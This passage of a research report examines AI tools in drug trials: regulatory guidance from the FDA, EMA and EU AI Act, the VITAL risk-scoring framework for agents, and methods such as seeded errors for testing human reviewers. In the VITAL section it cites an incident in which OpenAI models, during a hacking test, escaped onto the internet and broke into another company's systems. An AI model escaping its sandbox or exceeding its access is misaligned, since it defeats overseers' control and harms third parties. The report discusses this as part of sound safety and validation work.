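Reviewers also disagree about phase I. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* concludes that AI-discovered compounds advance through trials at about the same rate as others. One of its examples is DSP-1181, which had a good safety record in phase I but went no further. Such a drug could count as a success if success means that people tolerated it, but not if it means moving to phase II.

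Whatever the right figure is, it concerns how companies found the drugs, not how they ran the trials. Staff can test an AI-designed molecule in a trial where they choose the patients, score the endpoints and analyse the results without AI. A high success rate for such drugs would therefore not show whether using AI for record screening, biopsy scoring or outcome forecasts prevents failures. In *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, written for the consultancy Boston Consulting Group, Jayanth expects better choices of drug target to bring further gains in phases II and III.

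### Whether decision support makes trials fail less often

The studies of RECTIFIER, TrialGPT, AIM-NASH, Trial Pathfinder, PROCOVA, HINT and inClinico measured accuracy, speed, enrolment or statistical precision. None compared failure rates between trials run with the tool and similar trials run without it, so they provide no controlled evidence that AI decision support makes trials fail less often.

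RECTIFIER came closest to addressing a cause of trial failure, since it increased enrolment in one trial. Alto's ALTO-100 trial measured the outcome that matters most, whether the drug worked, and the drug failed in the patients the company had selected. The wider research also offers little evidence from use in trials. *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention* found that 77% of 121 studies were retrospective and that fewer than half applied their tool to an actual trial. Knapen and colleagues say that outcome prediction is maturing but that there is limited evidence that AI is clinically useful in trials.

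Industry averages cannot show whether AI has affected success rates. The overall success rate has fallen since 2014 while companies were adopting more AI, but other things changed too. The rate might have fallen further without AI, or AI might have made no difference.

### A study that could settle it

Researchers could test a model's forecasts without cancelling any trials. Several sponsors would have the model score each of their phase II trials before it starts, and an independent body would keep the scores sealed until the results are in. With 200 trials and a 30% success rate, the study would measure a sensitivity of 80% to within about 10 points and a specificity of 60% to within about 8. The sensitivity would show how often the model rejects drugs that work. The sponsors should define success in advance and compare the model with the historical average for each disease.

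The next step would be to randomise programmes. Half the teams would get the AI tools while they plan and run their phase II trials, and the other half would work as usual. The main outcome should be the number of successful drugs per programme, including cancelled programmes. Otherwise the AI group could lower its failure rate just by running fewer trials, as in the invented portfolio. Researchers would also have to follow the successful drugs into phase III, in case the AI tools had led teams to choose phase II endpoints that were easier to meet.

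If the tools raised the success rate from 30% to 40%, detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 360 programmes in each group. No single company could supply that many quickly, but Citeline counted almost 11,000 programmes over ten years, so a group of large sponsors could do it.

Testing whether the explanations help would require another group of teams that get the forecasts without them. If explanations accounted for half of the gain, so that 35% of programmes succeeded without them and 40% with them, each of these two groups would need almost 1,500 programmes. A smaller experiment like Jabbour's would be more practical. Researchers could give development teams forecasts for past trials with the names removed, including some from a model that relies on an irrelevant input such as the sponsor's name. They could then measure whether explanations make the teams more likely to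 reject the bad forecasts.

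## What medicines regulators ask of human reviewers and of explanations

Regulators ask whether an AI tool's output is reliable enough for the decision it supports. They do not require developers to prove that the tool makes trials fail less often. The most detailed test is in FDA draft guidance, which allows opaque models and advises sponsors to test the human reviewer and the AI together. European Union law puts more emphasis on human oversight, but it is unclear which trial tools the law covers, and its main duties do not apply yet.

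### The FDA's draft guidance

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI that produces information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality for use in a regulatory decision. The guidance is not binding. The word "should" in it indicates only a recommendation, and a sponsor may use any other approach that complies with the law.

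The FDA guidance is still a draft almost two years after publication. FDA labels it "Not for implementation", and Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* lists it as "still pending finalization". No final version seems to have appeared by mid-November 2026. RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* reports that the agency's drug centre plans 85 documents across 14 topics, including AI, but many of them were already on the previous list.

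Marty Makary, who championed AI as FDA commissioner, has left, and so has the agency's chief AI officer. In Bilodeau's *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026), the acting commissioner calls AI a top priority. But Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft lists as a contact, says it is unclear who now leads AI work across the agency. A final version of the draft may also use different terms, since FDA (2026) now calls AI "super intelligence" under a September executive order.

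The draft excludes drug discovery, as well as tools that only make work more efficient and do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results. It therefore covers software that scores an endpoint, such as AIM-NASH. It probably does not cover a sponsor's private forecast that a trial will fail, even though a wrong forecast could end the development of a drug that works.

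Recruitment software is harder to classify because it saves staff time but can also let an unsuitable patient into a trial. Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, point out that many such tools can influence a trial without appearing in its protocol. An inspector may then be unable to reconstruct how the AI affected a decision. Their paper scored the evidence for different uses of AI in running trials from 0 to 8, and no use scored above 6.

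### The seven steps

The FDA wants sponsors to establish a model's credibility, meaning justified trust in its performance for a particular context of use. The context of use is the model's exact role in answering a question, including what other evidence people will consider.

| Step | What the sponsor does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Defines the question the model will help to answer |
| 2 | Defines the context of use |
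| 3 | Assesses the model risk |
| 4 | Plans how to show that the output is credible |
| 5 | Carries out the plan |
| 6 | Reports the results and any departures from the plan |
| 7 | Decides whether the model is adequate for this use |

Model risk in step 3 depends on two ratings. Model influence is how much the AI's output contributes to the answer compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious and how likely the harm from a wrong answer would be. Risk rises with either rating, and a riskier model needs stricter performance targets and more detailed documentation.

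The sponsor must rate the consequence of a decision without considering how it will use the model. Adding a human check can therefore reduce the model's influence on the decision, but it cannot lower the consequence rating.

If the evidence is too weak at step 7, the sponsor can add other evidence to reduce the model's influence, test the model more rigorously or train it on more data. It can also add controls, change the modelling approach, or narrow or abandon the proposed use.

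### Who needs to stay in hospital

FDA illustrates the first three steps with a hypothetical drug, Drug A, that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The results showed that some people were at low risk, so the sponsor wants to use a model to identify them from their baseline characteristics and laboratory results. People the model labels low-risk would go home after the dose.

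The model alone would make this decision, so its influence is high. The consequence is also high, because someone sent home by mistake could have the reaction without proper treatment nearby. The model risk is therefore high.

The FDA does not say how a human check would change this rating, but it does consider one in another example. There, AI inspects images to see whether each vial of an injectable drug contains the right volume, and staff also measure the volume in a sample from each batch. These measurements make the model's influence low, so the model risk falls to medium even though the consequence is still high. The last row of the table applies the same reasoning to Drug A.

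| Use | Influence | Consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A: AI alone decides | High | High | High |
| Vials: staff also measure a sample | Low | High | Medium |
| Drug A: a doctor also assesses each participant | Low, if the assessment is independent | High | Medium |

The condition in the last row matters because the model's influence depends on what other evidence informs the decision. A doctor who examines the participant and reads the laboratory results before seeing the AI's label contributes such evidence. The model's influence should still count as high if the doctor sees only the words "low risk" and signs the form, because that review adds no evidence.

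Which participants the doctor assesses also matters. Suppose 1,000 people take Drug A, and 40 of them will have the reaction. The model labels 700 people low-risk, including four of the 40. If the doctor reviews only the 300 people labelled high-risk, those four go home without being assessed. To protect them, the doctor has to review the 700 people labelled low-risk.

Checking a random sample, as with the vials, would not work well here either. Measuring a sample of vials can reveal that the AI is misjudging a whole batch. But if the sponsor kept a random 70 of the 700 low-risk participants in hospital, those 70 would include, on average, fewer than one of the four.

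### Describing the model and testing the reviewer

Under step 4, FDA wants a description of the model's inputs, outputs, structure and training data, and the reason for choosing that type of model. The test data must be independent of the data used to build the model, for example by coming from another trial or health system. Performance figures need confidence intervals, and the sponsor should state the model's limitations and possible biases. For some low-risk models, the agency may ask for very little of this.

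This kind of explanation tells the regulator how the developer built the model. The draft does not call for a reason for each output, such as a heat map or a written rationale. It acknowledges that it may be difficult to understand how a model reaches its conclusions, and recommends documenting the methods to address this. It does not endorse any particular technique or rule out opaque models, so a sponsor can use an opaque model if the evidence is strong enough for the risk.

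The one sentence of advice on human review is that, if a person is in the loop, the evaluation should measure how well the person and the AI perform together, "rather than just the performance of the model in isolation". A sponsor that validated the Drug A model on past records would also have to test doctors using it. Jabbour's experiment shows why, since clinicians who saw a biased model's predictions became less accurate even when a heat map exposed the bias.

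Good performance before a trial may not last. The agency warns of data drift, in which new data differ from the data used to train the model. For Drug A, a new laboratory method could change the results the model relies on. The doctors' performance can also get worse if they get used to agreeing with the AI, so the sponsor would have reason to repeat the test of doctors and AI working together.

### The European Medicines Agency and the joint principles

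EMA published a reflection paper on AI in 2024, but its decisions on individual tools show more concretely what it accepts. It qualified AIM-NASH and PROCOVA, although both can rely on models that people cannot interpret directly. For AIM-NASH, it also asked PathAI for data to justify the human supervision, which is similar to the FDA's advice about testing people and AI together.

In January 2026, the two agencies issued ten joint principles for AI in drug development. EIN Presswire's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* lists their headings, which include "human-centric by design", "clear context of use", "risk-based performance assessment" and "clear, essential information". None of the headings requires explanations of individual outputs or a person to approve each one.

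FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* says that developers "can consider" the principles, so they are voluntary. They are useful mainly for showing that both agencies start from the context of use and the risk. Neither the principles nor the FDA's draft specifies how many errors a reviewer must catch.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding, and companies that break its rules on high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, *The EU AI Act*, 2026).

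*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) describes two ways a medical AI system can count as high-risk. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that an outside body must assess under other EU laws, such as those on medical devices. It can also have a use listed in the Act, such as prioritising emergency calls.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible. Users must be able to understand the system's output, question it, override it and stop the system. The article also names automation bias, which overseers should be able to keep in mind. Article 26 requires hospitals and other organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In an EU study cited by Dennstädt and colleagues, only 26% of hospital representatives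 felt ready for their obligations under the Act.

These duties concern what overseers are able to do, but Jabbour's experiment suggests that the freedom to disagree with a model is not enough. A developer could give overseers a good way to override the model and still have no evidence that they use it at the right time.

Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation, but only for certain decisions based on the Act's listed high-risk uses. A patient could therefore have no such right when a system is high-risk only because it is a medical device. Dennstädt and colleagues describe the right more broadly, writing that hospitals must explain the AI's role in a decision to affected individuals who ask.

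The next table compares the three sets of rules. The quotations in the "Joint principles" column are headings of those principles.

| | FDA draft | Joint principles | AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Describe the model to the agency | "Clear, essential information" | Users must be able to understand the output |
| Validation | Independent test data, with stricter targets at higher risk | "Risk-based performance assessment" | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
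| Human review | Test the person and the AI together | "Human-centric by design" | Trained overseers able to question, override and stop the system |
| Opaque models | Allowed with enough evidence | No heading excludes them | No general ban |
| Binding | No | No | Yes, once the duties apply |

### Which trial tools the AI Act covers

The Act exempts AI systems that developers build and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A drug trial is scientific research, so a sponsor could argue that software made only for trials is exempt. The opposing argument is that such software can affect patients' care, and a patient whom the Drug A model wrongly sends home is in the same danger whether or not the hospital calls the work research.

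The exemption is hardest to claim for software also used in ordinary care. TrialGPT 2.0 suggested trials to a tumour board deciding what to do for individual patients, and suggesting trials in that setting is arguably part of their treatment. A European hospital using a similar tool would have difficulty arguing that the tool was solely for research.

Even without the exemption, many trial tools may not be high-risk. Khan and Saeed stress that classification depends on a system's intended purpose, not the technique it uses. Software that scores biopsies to diagnose patients could count as a medical device, while the same software used only to compare two groups in a trial might not. Medical device law is even less likely to cover Trial Pathfinder, which helps a design team choose eligibility criteria and makes no decisions about individual patients. Official guidance or a court ruling would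 have to settle these cases.

Sponsors have more time before the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems take effect. Dennstädt and colleagues, writing in June 2026, give the date as August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has since postponed the duties. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

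The amendment could also reduce the duties themselves. Khan and Saeed explain that the European Commission may limit specific requirements for AI in regulated products if the laws on those products give equivalent protection. The oversight rules for a medical device could therefore differ from those in the original Act.

### VITAL and approval gates for AI agents

Most of the tools in the FDA's examples produce a single output that a person can review. An AI agent works through several steps, such as planning an analysis, searching databases and running calculations, so a reviewer who sees only the final report can miss an earlier error. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, propose a way to validate agents used in clinical development. Most of the researchers work at AstraZeneca, the trial services company IQVIA or the chipmaker NVIDIA, and AstraZeneca supported the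 project.

VITAL has four layers. A sponsor defines the use and its risk, sets up basic controls, tests the agent's behaviour, and keeps the evidence for auditors. The tests cover the agent's intermediate steps as well as its final answer, and include repeated runs, missing data and attempts to make the agent exceed its permissions.

The risk score is the product of four numbers:

R = A × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

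A runs from 1 for simple retrieval to 10 for an agent that changes its own decision rules. The other numbers start at 1 and rise when an action is harder to undo, harder to understand or more likely to affect patients. A score below 5 is low risk, 5 to under 10 is moderate, 10 to under 20 is high, 20 to under 35 is very high, and 35 or above is critical. Burugupalli and colleagues applied the formula to four uses.

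| Use | Calculation | Rating | What a person must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing disease patterns and treatments | 8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 10.0 | High | Research question, patient group, analysis plan and final report |
| Choosing trial sites | 5.5 × 1 × 1.25 × 1 = 6.9 | Moderate | Final choice of sites and their activation |
| Forecasting enrolment and suggesting remedies | 6 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 11.7 | High | Any remedy before staff carry it out |
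| Comparing trial designs | 9 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 30.4 | Very high | Assumptions, weights, scenarios and final design |

VITAL also protects patients by setting a minimum rating of high for any agent that affects eligibility. Suppose an agent recommends people for a trial, with A at 5, easily reversible advice (1), partly explainable reasoning (1.25) and an effect on eligibility (1.5). Its score is 5 × 1 × 1.25 × 1.5, or about 9.4, which would be moderate without the minimum.

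The approval gates do not reduce these scores. VITAL rates the risk before considering controls, treats human review as one of the controls, and requires the sponsor to test it. A company can then assess the remaining risk. Unlike VITAL, the FDA's method includes other evidence in the first rating, so a weak human check could lower that rating before anyone has shown that the check works.

The position of a gate also matters. In the site selection example, an agent might correctly read the protocol and each hospital's past enrolment but leave out the hospitals' current capacity. A manager who sees only the ranking could approve it without noticing the omission. If the gate comes too early, the manager approves a sensible plan but has little control over what the agent does next. Burugupalli and colleagues regard oversight as effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority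 and time to prevent harm.

A gate also fails if the agent can get around it. VITAL therefore bases A on what the agent could do if its controls failed, including any accounts and networks it could reach. Burugupalli and colleagues cite an incident in which OpenAI's models, during a test of their hacking ability, escaped onto the internet and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Trial software is a very different setting, but the incident is a good reason to restrict an agent's access directly instead of relying on instructions given to it.

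The ratings are less precise than they look because the multipliers are illustrative. When the researchers used smaller multipliers, the disease analysis and the enrolment tool fell from high to moderate, and the trial design tool fell from very high to high. They recommend that each organisation set its own values, which is practical but lets a company choose the numbers that determine how much testing it must do.

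Nobody has yet shown that VITAL catches more failures than existing methods. Only two of the four uses are based on real systems, both from AstraZeneca, and the paper reports no error rates for them. The researchers plan to evaluate three to five systems over 12 to 18 months, and may measure whether independent assessors choose the same rating and what share of a list of known failures the validation detects.

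### Whether the reviewer only adds a signature

One objection to any rule that requires human approval is that the reviewer may approve the AI's output without checking it. The company then has a record of oversight and someone to blame, even though the AI in effect made the decision. Automation bias makes this more likely.

In April 2026, the FDA issued a warning letter to a drug manufacturer that had used AI to write product specifications, manufacturing procedures and control records, according to Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts*. When inspectors found gaps in the company's process validation, its representatives reportedly said they had not known about the requirements because the AI had not flagged them. Mondaq advises keeping records showing that reviewers find and correct gaps in the AI's work. The case concerned manufacturing, but a trial sponsor could make the same mistake by relying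 on AI to flag the requirements for a protocol.

One way to test reviewers is to count overrides, the cases where they reject or change the AI's output. Burugupalli and colleagues recommend logging overrides, edits and rejected recommendations. No overrides in thousands of cases would be a warning sign unless the AI was almost perfect.

The number of overrides alone is hard to interpret. Suppose the doctor in the Drug A trial overrides 14 of the 700 low-risk labels, or 2%. Those 14 people could include all four who will have the reaction, or none of them. A doctor who overrode every label would keep all four safe but make the model useless. Review rules can also lower the override rate, as with AIM-NASH, where a pathologist cannot reject a score that is only one point off.

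The sponsor can get a clearer answer by seeding errors, which means mixing outputs it knows to be wrong with correct ones and counting how many of each the reviewer rejects. For Drug A, it could take 40 past participants who had the reaction, label them low-risk, and mix their records with several hundred correctly labelled ones. If the doctor catches 10 of the 40, the detection rate is 25%, with an uncertainty range of about 14% to 40%. The number of correct labels the doctor rejects shows how many people the doctor would keep in hospital unnecessarily.

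The seeded errors must resemble those the AI makes. Most doctors would notice a low-risk label on someone with an extremely abnormal laboratory result, but might miss a label that was wrong because the record lacked an important result. Reviewers who know that a test is under way may also be unusually careful, so it is better to spread the seeded cases over several months of ordinary work. The sponsor has to remove them before they can affect a patient's care or the trial's data, which is fairly easy with past records.

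The FDA does not ask for seeded errors in its draft, and PathAI did not include them in its validation of AIM-NASH. Using them would fit the agency's advice to test the person and the AI together, and could make the rating of model influence more realistic. A doctor who catches 25% of wrong low-risk labels would, on average, stop one of the four people in the Drug A example from going home. With three still at risk, the sponsor would have little justification for lowering the model's influence from high to low.
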